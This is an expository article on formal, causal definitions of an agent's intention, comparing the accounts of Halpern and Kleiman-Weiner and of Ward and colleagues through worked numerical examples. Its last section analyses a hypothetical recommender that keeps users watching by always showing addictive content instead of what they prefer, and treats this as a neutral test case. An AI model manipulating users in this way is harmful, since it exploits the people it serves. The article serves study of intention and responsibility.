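# Counterfactual and causal definitions of intention in agents

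## Intention as the reason for a choice: the question and the tools

People use the notion of intention to separate what an agent was trying to achieve from everything else it caused. Philosophers have long argued over it, courts have to decide whether defendants had it, and over roughly the last decade computer scientists have tried to define it mathematically in terms of causes and choices, so that anyone can check a claim about what a person or a machine intended. Their definitions differ in detail but share the idea that an agent intends an outcome when that outcome is the reason for its choice. One way to find the reason is to imagine the outcome happening some other way and see whether the agent would still need to act.

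*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) provides a good running example. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance payment, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, which it does. Most people would say that Bob intended to get the money but did not intend to destroy the car, although he knowingly did both with the same fire. A definition of intention has to reproduce that difference and explain where it comes from.

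### Three things called intention

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret* (1998) calls Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action. *Intention* introduces the subject under three heads, and Bob's case illustrates each. On Monday he may intend to burn the garage on Friday, even if he hasn't bought matches yet, which is intention for the future. On Friday he burns it intentionally, rather than accidentally by dropping a cigarette. He also burns it with the intention of collecting the insurance.

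Intending to do something, doing it intentionally, and acting with an intention are different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book, and so has an intention but has not acted. The difference between acting intentionally and acting with an intention is harder to see. The usual example is a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house. He learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping for his pay. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, he poisons the household intentionally, though he neither intends nor desires the harm. Anscombe, who devised the example, held that he does not poison them intentionally. For her, an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and that sense is fixed by a range of answers.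 The man's reply that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job falls outside that range. There is much less dispute about the intention with which he pumps, which doesn't include poisoning people if his reply is sincere.

The formal definitions mostly address this last, steadier notion. Ward and colleagues explicitly formalise the intention with which an agent acts, and leave aside intentional action and intention for the future. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define both whether an agent intended to perform an action (roughly, it had at least one alternative and expected none to be better) and which outcomes it intended by performing it. The second definition is the one that matters for Bob.

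These definitions can be traced to Anscombe's question "Why?". Asked why he is burning the garage, Bob could truthfully answer "for the insurance" but not "to destroy Alice's car". He might lie, though, and Anscombe herself asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by what they say. A formal definition should let us find the answer without relying on Bob's word.

### The garage as a causal model

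The tool for this is a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on others. Some of the variables describe background facts outside the agent's control. A setting (Halpern calls it a "context") is a complete specification of those facts. Given the setting and the agent's action, the equations determine everything else.

Ward and colleagues draw the garage case as a graph without numbers. The version below adds a background fact, a cost and some figures, all invented for illustration.

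- D → I → U: setting the fire (D) leads to the insurance payment (I), which adds to Bob's utility (U)
- D → C: setting the fire destroys Alice's car (C)
- D → U: setting the fire costs Bob his garage
- E → I: whether the insurer honours claims (E) also affects the payment

D, I, C and E each take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. The equations are:

I = D × E
C = D
U = 100 × I − 30 × D

The payment is worth 100 to Bob, and the garage is worth 30. The car does not appear in the equation for U because Bob does not care about it either way. D has no equation because it is Bob's decision.

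Two settings are possible. If the insurer honours claims, burning the garage gains Bob 70; if it refuses, he loses 30. Suppose he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the insurer pays. His expected utility from burning the garage, the average of the two results weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 30 = 50. Leaving the garage alone gives him 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility burns it.

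An intervention sets a variable by hand. To set I to 1, we replace the equation I = D × E with I = 1 and leave the other equations alone. As Halpern and Pass (2025) explain in *Causality Without Causal Models*, an intervention can affect only what is downstream of the variable. Ordinary thinking about "what if" is less strict. Someone who hears that Bob's insurer paid out will infer that there was a fire, but setting the payment by hand gives no evidence of one. Limiting effects to what is downstream lets us use the model to find reasons. If imagining the money always meant imagining the fire too, we could never ask what Bob would do if he already had the money. Setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway also leaves every other variable unchanged, a property that *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) calls "consistency". For example, if Bob burns the garage,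 setting C to 1 by hand changes nothing.

### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test of intention is whether an agent would still have reason to choose its action if the outcome were certain without it. As a first approximation, Ward and colleagues say that the agent intended to cause the outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In Bob's case, the other action is to leave the garage standing.

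| Bob's action | Set by hand | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Burns the garage | Nothing | 50 |
| Leaves it standing | Nothing | 0 |
| Leaves it standing | The insurance pays (I = 1) | 100 |
| Leaves it standing | Alice's car burns (C = 1) | 0 |

If the payment is certain, leaving the garage alone is worth 100, more than the fire was. Bob then has no reason to burn it, so he intended to get the money. If the destruction of the car is certain instead, leaving the garage alone is still worth nothing and the fire is still worth 50. Bob would still burn the garage, so the destruction of the car was a side effect. This holds even if he regrets losing the car. If that loss lowers his utility by 10, the fire is worth 40 and leaving the garage alone is worth −10, because the car burns either way.

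The guarantee also removes the risk that the insurer refuses to pay, a risk the fire does not remove. A fairer comparison would guarantee the payment only in the setting where the fire would have brought it. Leaving the garage standing is then worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, and the verdict is the same. In other cases it matters which settings the guarantee covers, and the later definition of Ward and colleagues accounts for this.

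The words "just as good" also matter. In the original graph the fire itself makes no difference to Bob, so once the money is certain he is indifferent between burning and not burning. Ward and colleagues' test still counts the money as intended, because not burning would be just as good. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts their definition and adds a version for practical use, in which an outcome is intended if the agent would have chosen differently had the outcome been going to occur regardless. An indifferent Bob might still burn the garage out of habit, and this version would then not count the money as intended, so the weaker "just as good" condition is safer.

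Suppose now that Bob wrongly believes his insurer pays only for fires that spread to somebody else's property. His desires, the fire and the ruined car are the same as before, but his model of the world has I = C × E in place of I = D × E. The fire is still worth 50 to him. But if the car were certain to burn without his help, he would expect the insurance to pay with probability 0.8 while his garage stayed standing, which is worth 80. Given this belief, he intends to destroy the car as his means to the money.

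This is why the test has to use the agent's subjective model, meaning the causal model, probabilities and utilities that the agent acts on. The real insurer has no such rule, so a test based on the real insurer would have wrongly implied that Bob did not intend something he was trying to do. Ignoring the agent's beliefs can also make an unintended outcome look intended. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who plans to kill his uncle and on the way runs over a pedestrian, not knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle.

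Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow the agent to be unsure which equations are true. This has a slightly awkward result for the simple test. Suppose Bob gives probability p to the rule about other people's property. With the car certain to burn, leaving the garage standing is worth 80 × p, which is at least 50 only when p is at least 0.625. Under the test, Bob intended to destroy the car if p is above 0.625 and did not if p is below it, even though his belief in the rule is a matter of degree and nothing in him changes abruptly at that point.

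### Causes: Suzy and Billy

Intentionally causing something involves causing it, so the definitions also need an account of causation. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates general claims ("smoking causes lung cancer") from claims about a particular case ("David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year"). Judgments about what an agent did are of the second kind, which is called actual causation.

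The simplest account of actual causation is the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases. It involves varying the act and checking whether the outcome changes. The test of intention roughly reverses this, since it involves fixing the outcome and checking whether the act still has a point. Without the fire there would have been no payment and no burnt car, so Bob's act is a but-for cause of both, and causation alone cannot show which he intended.

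But-for causation fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Nearly everyone wants to call it the cause anyway. Such cases are called preemption.

Halpern and Pass set the story out with five variables: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT), Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH), Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact (BH), and the bottle shatters (BS). Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and hers does not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits:

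SH = ST
BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, otherwise 0
BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, otherwise 0

When both throw, SH is 1, BH is 0 and the bottle shatters. Setting ST to 0 makes SH 0, which makes BH 1, so the bottle still shatters and the but-for test fails to identify Suzy's throw as a cause. The remedy is to hold BH at its actual value of 0, since Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle. If ST is then set to 0, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw counts as an actual cause. This method does not work for Billy's throw, which would make a difference only if SH were set to 0, and Suzy's rock did in fact hit.

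Under this definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and if, with certain other facts held as they actually were, changing the event would have prevented the outcome. A final condition excludes irrelevant parts from the cause: dropping a lit cigarette may cause a fire, but dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing does not. Earlier versions by Halpern and Judea Pearl, from 2001 and 2005, also allowed other facts to be set to values they never had, such as Billy not throwing, and then needed an extra condition to keep Billy from counting as a cause. Halpern simplified the definition by no longer allowing this. He says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any such definition is the right one, and hopes at most to show that his is useful. The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If it includes only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and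 Billy play exactly the same part, so no definition could count one as a cause and not the other.

Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its subjective model. So an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome it believes it cannot influence.

### The rival answers

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that a close variant of the simple test is "not quite right", partly because an agent with two motives, each enough by itself, would act even if one of them were already satisfied. They look instead for the smallest group of outcomes the agent was trying to affect, compared with a chosen list of alternatives. Ward and colleagues build on this by picking out particular outcomes in particular settings.

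In a passage that *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) takes up, the legal philosopher Duff proposed a different test, under which agents intend those effects whose absence would, in their own eyes at the time, make the action a failure. Bob's fire fails if the insurer refuses to pay, but not if the car survives. Duff's test keeps the act and removes the outcome, while the counterfactual test does the reverse, and the two agree about Bob. The law also has a category, oblique intent, for results that a person knowingly causes without aiming at them, and the car's destruction may belong there. Michael Bratman's planning theory treats intention as a commitment that shapes later deliberation, which fits Bob on Monday better than Bob on Friday. On the causal theory of action, which owes most to Donald Davidson, an action is intentional if the agent's attitudes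 caused it in the right way, and the right way is notoriously hard to specify.

Bob can count as intending to get the money under all of these definitions. They differ on the car, on outcomes that would have come about whatever the agent did, and on the agent who gets what it wanted by accident. These differences reflect an older disagreement about what an intention is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers since Davidson have treated it as a mental state that explains action. Anscombe held that calling an action intentional does not mention any extra feature the action has at the time. The counterfactual definitions fit neither view neatly. Their test requires the agent's beliefs and preferences, but they treat the intention itself as a fact about what would have left the agent with no reason to act, rather than as a further mental state.

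## Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition: what the agent was trying to affect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the counterfactual test and revise it to handle counterexamples. They define what it means for an agent to intend an action, to intend to affect a variable, and to intend to bring about a particular value of that variable. All three definitions depend on the agent's epistemic state, their term for its subjective model, which can include more than one causal model.

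In the formulas below, s stands for one causal model together with one setting. EU(a) is the expected utility of doing action a:

EU(a) = Σ Pr(s) × U(a, s)

Here Pr(s) is the probability the agent gives to s, U(a, s) is the utility of the world that results from doing a in s, and the sum runs over every s the agent thinks possible.

### An intended action

An agent intended its action a if:

- it did a;
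- it had at least one other action available;
- EU(a) ≥ EU(b) for every available action b.

The second condition rules out cases like an epileptic's seizure, which nobody would call intended, since the person could not have done otherwise. Someone who acts with a gun to his head is a harder case. He did not intend his action if it is the only feasible one in the model, but he did if refusing and dying is also feasible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept both answers and leave the choice to whoever builds the model.

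The inequality assumes that agents maximise expected utility. On this definition, someone who pours another drink while judging that it would be better to stop did not intend to pour it, unless we treat the pouring itself as proof that his utilities favour it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents don't really have complete probabilities and utilities, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule. They suggest trying other rules, such as choosing the action whose worst result is least bad, but do not develop any.

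### Intending to affect a variable

To find out what an agent was trying to affect, we compare its action a with some alternative b, after giving b some of the effects of a. Let EU(b | X as under a) be the expected utility of doing b when, in each s, we set the variables in X to the values they would have if the agent did a. The alternatives come from a reference set, REF(a), which does not include a.

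The agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a if there is a set O′, containing all of O and possibly more, such that:

(a) EU(a) ≤ EU(b | O′ as under a) for at least one b in REF(a);

(b) for every smaller set O\* inside O′, EU(a) > EU(b | O\* as under a) for every b in REF(a).

Condition (a) is the counterfactual test. It holds if some alternative would be at least as good as a once the variables in O′ have the values that a would give them. Condition (b) requires O′ to be minimal, meaning that no proper subset of O′ satisfies condition (a).

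In the garage case, if the payment is fixed at whatever value the fire would have given it, leaving the garage standing is worth 80 to Bob and the fire is worth 50, so (a) holds. If nothing is fixed, leaving the garage standing is worth 0, so (b) also holds. Bob therefore intends to affect the payment.

The calculation needs a utility for a world in which the insurer pays and nothing has burned. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, raises this as a problem when applying the definition to a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance. Ashton asks whether the man should get the utility of a payout in an impossible world where the plane never exploded and, if so, whether the utility function already contains causal information. The worry has some force, because if Bob's utilities gave no value to a payout without a fire, leaving the garage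 standing would still be worth 0 with the payment fixed, and the definition would no longer count him as intending to get the money. The natural reply is that Bob wants the money however he gets it, and his utilities should reflect this.

### Two deaths

Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is going to have lunch with Sibella. In one version of the story, he gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and is indifferent to Sibella. In the other, he gains 50 from each death. Going to jail would cost him 200, but suppose for now that he is sure he won't be caught. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 in both versions, and not planting it is worth the following:

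| Deaths fixed as under the bomb | Only Rufus's death has value | Each death is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

The simple test gives the wrong answer when each death is worth 50. If Rufus had been about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still have planted the bomb to kill Sibella, since planting would be worth 100 and not planting 50. He would also have planted it if Rufus had been wearing a bomb-proof vest (50 against 0). The same reasoning applies with Sibella in place of Rufus. Considered one at a time, then, neither death would count as intended, although Louis wanted both. This is why the definition allows O′ to be larger than O. Fixing both deaths makes not planting worth 100, the same as planting, but fixing only one does not. The two deaths therefore form a minimal set, and Louis intends to affect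 each of them.

When Louis values only Rufus's death, condition (b) prevents Sibella's death from counting as intended. Fixing both deaths again removes Louis's reason to plant the bomb, but fixing Rufus's death alone is enough. The pair is therefore not minimal, and Sibella's death is a side effect.

Condition (b) has to cover every smaller set for this to work. Ashton's restatement covers only the smaller sets that still contain O, so it is not equivalent to the original, though Ashton says it is. Under the restatement, to test whether Louis intends to affect Sibella's death, we would compare the pair only with her death alone, which fails (a). The pair would pass as minimal, and her death would count as intended. Any side effect could be made to count as intended in this way, by adding it to a set that already works.

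A risk of jail can change which sets are minimal, but it doesn't change what Louis intends to affect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no figure for the risk, but if planting the bomb carries a probability q of jail, then planting it is worth 100 − 200q, so Louis has reason to do it only if q is below 0.5. In the version where he wants both deaths, once q reaches 0.25, a guarantee of either death is enough to stop him. Each death is then a minimal set by itself, and he still intends to affect both.

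In the conference version of the paper, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner required the alternative in (a) to be strictly better than a. With both deaths fixed and no risk of jail, Louis's two options tie at 100, so under that wording he intended neither death. The definition given above comes from the longer version, which allows a tie in (a) and so avoids this mistake.

The drawback is that (b) no longer allows ties. The empty set is one of the smaller sets, so a must be strictly better than every alternative in the reference set before anything is fixed. Suppose Bob could light the fire equally well with matches or a lighter, and the reference set for using matches contains both using the lighter and leaving the garage alone. The lighter ties with the matches at 50, so (b) fails for every non-empty set, and Bob doesn't count as intending to affect anything, not even the payment. The conference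 wording handles this case correctly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't discuss the case, and the easiest remedy is to leave the lighter out of the reference set.

### Which alternatives to compare

An earlier version of the theory, which Kleiman-Weiner and others built on influence diagrams, compared an action with every other action available. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner restrict the comparison because of a philanthropist called Daniel. He can fund a program that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, or another that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either program costs 1. He can also do nothing. The first program is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so he chooses it. The alternatives are worth the following:

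| Fixed at the first program's level | Second program | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 0 |
| Schools (5) | 9 | 5 |
| Clinics (4) | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, fixing the schools is enough, because the second program rises to 9. Fixing the clinics is not enough. Since the schools are enough alone, the pair is not minimal, and Daniel intends to affect only the schools, as if the 4 clinics he pays for were a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this result problematic. If he is compared only with someone who does nothing, fixing either good alone is not enough but fixing both is, so he intends to affect both.

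Adding an alternative to the reference set can only make condition (a) easier to satisfy. Smaller sets of outcomes can then satisfy it, and when one does, no larger set containing it is minimal.

Sometimes a larger reference set gives the better answer. Suppose a man can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Each life saved is worth 10 to him, any rescue subtracts 1 for time and trouble, and saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, which subtracts another 10.5. Saving the two is worth 20 − 1 − 10.5 = 8.5 and saving George is worth 9, so he saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to affect only whether George lives, since with George fixed as safe he could do nothing and have 10. That leaves out his concern for his shoes, which is important to his choice. If we add the rescue of Tom and Jim to the reference set, he also intends to spare his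 shoes, because with the shoes fixed as undamaged that rescue is worth 19, well above 9. He still does not count as intending that Tom and Jim go unsaved. With either of them fixed as unsaved, the double rescue is worth −1.5, so their not being saved gives him no reason to choose George.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that what an agent intends can depend on which alternative his action is compared with. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, rather than one that pays the same and pleases his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, and working takes away 1, so the job he takes is worth 7 and the other 6. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If he could have only the money without working, he would have 5, and if he could have only her admiration,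 he would have 3, so he would still take the job. If he could have both, he would have 8 and would not work. Compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain that the money is a given in that comparison because everyone expected him to take the other job.

But the definition excludes Daniel's clinics from what he intended for much the same reason it excludes this man's wages. The second program supports plenty of clinics anyway, just as the other job pays the same. It seems more consistent to treat both verdicts as answers to why the agent chose one option rather than another. Daniel would mention the schools if asked why he chose the first program rather than the second, and both schools and clinics if asked why he gave anything at all. On this reading, we can't fully list what Daniel intended until we say what the alternative was.

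### A disastrous alternative

The freedom to choose the reference set can produce intentions that nobody would recognise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver values arriving at work at 10. The road takes time he values at 2, so taking it is worth 8 to him. Staying at home is worth 0. Cutting across a crowded square would take time he values at only 1, but it would kill several people, which he counts as a loss of 1,000. He takes the road, as he does every morning, without thinking of the square.

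If the reference set contains only staying at home, he intends to get to work. If we add crossing the square and fix the number of deaths at none, crossing is worth 9, which beats the road. By taking the road he therefore counts as intending that the people in the square live, even though he was only driving to work. By the same method, we could attribute good intentions to any ordinary act, one for each harmful alternative the agent would have preferred if it did no harm.

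Not every disaster has this effect. Driving into a wall would not get him to his destination, so even without the injury it is worth less than taking the road. Adding the wall to the set changes nothing as long as staying at home is also in it. If the wall is the only alternative, however, he counts as intending both to arrive and to avoid the injury.

The square and the rescue of Tom and Jim have the same structure. In both cases the agent turns down an option that would be better without one bad feature, and the definition counts avoiding that feature as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want that verdict about the shoes, but hardly anyone would want it about the square. Nothing in the probabilities and utilities distinguishes the cases.

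Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the objection that the reference set can be chosen ad hoc, and answer that there are principled reasons for restricting it. People often compare what they are doing with doing nothing, or with what everyone expects of them, and the set may also include what society regards as the moral option. In general, they expect it to contain the actions that are appropriate from various viewpoints, such as keeping costs down or doing what is best for society. They accept that people may still disagree about the right model, and say this is normal for questions of causation and responsibility. They say the same about the choice of variables, which determines their verdict on a trolley problem where a man's body stops the trolley.

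This defence handles the case of the square, since driving through a crowd isn't appropriate from any reasonable viewpoint. It works less well for Daniel's case, because the second program is entirely appropriate from the viewpoint of somebody who needs a clinic. The rule would therefore allow that program again, and the clinics would once more not count as intended. The rule also adds a moral judgement to what looked like a question about the agent's mind. Whether the man intended to save his shoes now depends partly on whether society thinks he should have saved Tom and Jim.

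Doing nothing is not always a neutral comparison either. Ashton points out that someone with a duty of care can commit some crimes by failing to act. And an agent who does nothing has to be compared with something else, because an action can't be in its own reference set.

One could instead admit only the alternatives that the agent considered. The square would then be excluded, because the driver never thought of it, but the man on the bank presumably did think about his shoes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which adapts the definition to situations with several decision-makers, describes the reference set as "alternative decisions under consideration", which could be read this way. But we would then need to know how the agent deliberated, which we can't infer from its probabilities and utilities.

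### From a variable to a value

A surgeon removes part of a patient's lung, believing that nothing else can save him from cancer, and the patient dies from the operation. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but he certainly did not intend the patient's death. Knowing which variable an agent was trying to affect is therefore not enough, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a further definition. The agent intends to bring about O = o by doing a if:

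(a) it intends to affect O by doing a;

(b) it gives a positive probability to some s in which doing a results in O = o;

(c) setting O to o by intervention gives at least as much expected utility as setting it to any other value that might result from the action a.

The longer version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper has a misprint in (c), with the same value on both sides of the inequality, but (c) is correct in the conference version.

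Suppose the surgeon values a cure at 100, the patient's death at 0 and the operation itself at −5. The operation has a 30 per cent chance of curing the patient, who will die without it. The expected value of operating is therefore 30 − 5 = 25. If the patient's fate were fixed as it would be under the operation, not operating would be worth 30, so the surgeon intends to affect that fate. Cure and death are both possible results of operating, but operating is worth 95 with the cure fixed and −5 with death fixed, so he intends only the cure. He intends the cure even though it never came. As Ashton notes, a definition that doesn't require success suits a legal system that also punishes failed attempts.

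Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner doubt whether "intends" is the right word when success is unlikely. It sounds strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, or that a surgeon with a 30 per cent chance of success intends to cure the patient; we usually say "hopes". They think their definition fits ordinary usage best when the action's results are certain or nearly so.

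In law, a low chance of success does not rule out intent. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes an assassin who shoots from so far away that he knows he will probably miss, but who happens to kill his target. He still directly intended to hit the victim, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Condition (b) is consistent with this because it requires only a positive probability. The lottery may seem different because the buyer cannot influence the draw once he has his ticket, whereas the assassin takes aim.

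Condition (c) is harder to defend, because it allows an agent to intend only the best possible value. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark that a ticket buyer might be happy with any prize over $10,000, and that a surgeon might be happy with a ten-year remission. They add that "hopes" might cover all reasonably good outcomes, but they do not include this in the definition.

The omission can give odd results. If the operation instead had a 5 per cent chance of a complete cure, worth 100, and a 60 per cent chance of a ten-year remission, worth 90, the remission would contribute 54 to the operation's expected utility and the cure 5. Yet under (c) the surgeon would intend only the cure. Ward and colleagues object more generally that an agent may not count as intending the outcome that was its reason for acting, merely because a better one was possible. They also object that an agent can count as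 intending to bring about an outcome in settings where it cannot influence that outcome. The definition identifies the best value of the variable but not the settings in which the action makes the difference.

### How hard intention is to compute

The time needed to check whether an agent intended its action grows only polynomially with the number of possible causal settings and the number of actions. Checking what the agent intended to bring about is harder, because we have to find a set of variables that satisfies (a) and then show that no smaller set inside it does. With 30 variables, there are over a billion sets to try.

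This pattern, in which something must exist such that a condition holds for all of something else, is typical of a class of problems called Σ₂ᵖ. Computer scientists generally believe this class contains harder problems than the better-known class NP, where a proposed solution is quick to check. Deciding whether an action is part of an actual cause is known to be among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding intention is too.

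Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are not very worried about the amount of computation in practice, since few outcomes usually matter to an agent's utility. If minimal sets have at most k members, the work grows polynomially with the number of variables, with k as the exponent. With 30 variables and sets of at most three, there are 4,525 sets to try. A smaller reference set also saves work, which is one reason they give for not comparing an action with every alternative.

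## Ward and colleagues' definition: intending an outcome in a particular setting

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) first identify the variable that an agent was trying to affect, then choose the best value that variable could take. This method can fail because an agent's choice may affect a variable in some settings but not in others. Ward and colleagues keep the idea of a minimal set but apply it to settings as well as variables, so that an agent can intend an outcome in one setting and not in another. They reach their definition through three informal versions, each fixing a fault in the one before.

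### From one outcome to several settings

The simplest version is the test already applied to Bob's garage. It covers one outcome at a time, but people often act for several reasons. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity because she wants to help people, seem good to her friends and get the tax deduction. If donating achieved only one of these aims, she would rather keep her money. Donating also signs her up to the charity's newsletter, which is a side effect.

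Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 to Alice, the donation costs her 6 and the newsletter is worth nothing. Donating is then worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she could have one of the benefits without donating, keeping her money would be worth 4, so she would still donate. The simple test therefore wrongly implies that she intended none of the three. If two benefits were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth 8, so she would not donate.

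Under the second version, an outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set that passes the test and no smaller part of that set passes. Any two of Alice's three benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. She doesn't intend the newsletter, because any set that passes with it also passes without it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner used the same approach for Louis's two victims.

The example depends on the cost of the donation. Ward and colleagues say only that one benefit would not be enough to make Alice give. That is also true if the donation costs 10, but donating then has a net value of only 2, and she would keep her money if any one benefit were guaranteed, so the simple test would give the right answer. With these benefits, it fails only if the donation costs less than 8. The counterfactual test depends on whether somebody would stop acting once a reason was taken care of, which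 is a different question from whether that reason would be enough to make them act.

The second version can't distinguish an outcome the agent intentionally causes from one that happens by luck. A spy in an enemy navy sends signals to its submarines, hoping to lead them into a minefield that may lie to the east or the west. When a signal arrives, he intentionally causes the submarine to go east if the mines are in the east, and west if they are in the west. But sometimes the signal doesn't arrive, and the submarine goes in a random direction. If it happens to go into the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted but didn't intentionally cause it, since the submarine would have gone there whatever signal he had sent. The second version misses this difference because it treats the submarine's direction as a single thing that the spy either intends or doesn't.

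The third version therefore requires the set of settings to be minimal too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 per cent of signals arrive, that a submarine in the minefield is worth 1 to the spy, and that his alternative is to signal the safe direction. Luring the submarine is worth 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, with the 0.1 coming from cases where the signal is lost and the submarine guesses wrong. Signalling the safe direction is worth 0.1. If we guarantee that the submarine enters the minefield whenever the signal arrives, signalling the safe direction is also worth 0.9. The minimal set therefore excludes the settings where the signal is lost, because we don't need to guarantee anything in them.

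### The formal definition

Ward and colleagues introduce a "contextual intervention", which replaces a variable's equation only in chosen settings, whereas an ordinary intervention replaces it in every setting. For example, we could set Bob's insurance payment I to 1 in the setting where the insurer honours claims and keep I = D × E in the setting where it refuses.

Ward and colleagues define intention for policies instead of single actions. A policy is a rule for what the agent does given what it observes, such as "signal east if the mines are in the east, and west if they are in the west". The model contains one decision, and its probabilities and utilities are the agent's own.

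Write EU(π) for the expected utility of following a policy π. An agent that follows π intentionally causes the outcome of the variables in O, in a setting e, if:

1. there is a set of variables Y, containing all of O and possibly more, and each variable in Y has its own set of settings, which includes e for every variable in O;
2. there is an alternative policy π′ in the reference set such that EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ | Y as under π, in those settings);
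3. no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies condition 2.

The "outcome" of a variable is the value it takes in e when the agent follows π. Because each variable has its own settings in condition 1, an agent can intend different things in different circumstances. For example, Alice's donation helps people every year, but she might get the tax deduction only in years when she owes tax.

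Condition 2 is the counterfactual test. Bob's case satisfies it if we fix the payment only in the setting where the insurer honours claims, because leaving the garage standing is then worth 80 and burning it is worth 50. The case fails the test if we fix nothing, so that setting is needed. In the setting where the insurer refuses, Bob gets no payment whether or not he burns the garage, so fixing the payment there adds nothing, and condition 3 excludes that setting. Bob therefore intentionally causes the payment where the insurer pays, but he does not intentionally cause its absence where the insurer refuses. The 2018 definition also implies that he intended to bring about the payment, but it does not distinguish the setting where the fire gets him the money from the one where it doesn't.

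The conference version of Ward and colleagues' paper, published in May 2024, and the longer version with full proofs give the same definition but number their theorems differently.

### The recommender

Ward and colleagues use a content recommender as their running example. The user prefers comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the recommender has inferred which from past interactions. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything addictive and anything that matches their taste. The recommender's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. It therefore has two best policies, matching the user's taste and always showing addictive content, which both give a utility of 1.

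Suppose it always shows addictive content. We compare this policy with always showing comedy. The table gives the expected utility of always showing comedy when we fix watching in various settings to what it would be under the addictive policy.

| Settings where watching is fixed | Always showing comedy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| User prefers comedy | 0.5 |
| User prefers drama | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

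If we fix watching for the user who prefers drama, showing comedy becomes as good for the recommender as showing addictive content, and fixing anything less would not make them equal. So the recommender intentionally causes the user to watch when they prefer drama. It does not intentionally cause them to watch when they prefer comedy, because they would also have watched if it had shown them comedy.

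Ward and colleagues say simply that the recommender intentionally causes the user to watch, because any alternative would be just as good if the user were going to watch regardless. Getting this result for both tastes requires another alternative. Compared with always showing drama, the addictive policy makes a difference only to the user who prefers comedy. If the reference set contains both alternatives, the recommender intentionally causes watching in both settings, but a different alternative shows this in each.

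### Two complaints about the best outcome

Suppose now that the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender high utility but isn't something it can cause. Ward and colleagues use this case to support their objections that "intends to bring about" can include outcomes the agent can't influence and can leave out the agent's actual reason for acting.

Suppose the user is asleep with probability 0.2 and otherwise equally likely to prefer comedy or drama. Watching awake is worth 1 and "watching" asleep is worth 2, because the app runs for longer. Showing addictive content then has an expected value of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends to affect how the user watches and to bring about the best outcome that might result, which is watching asleep. It does not intend the user to watch awake, although this is its only reason for showing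 addictive content.

The newer definition reverses both results. Always showing comedy is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the user who prefers drama is guaranteed to watch, that value rises to 1.2, the same as the addictive policy's. The sleeping user would have left the app running under any policy, so that user's setting belongs to no minimal set.

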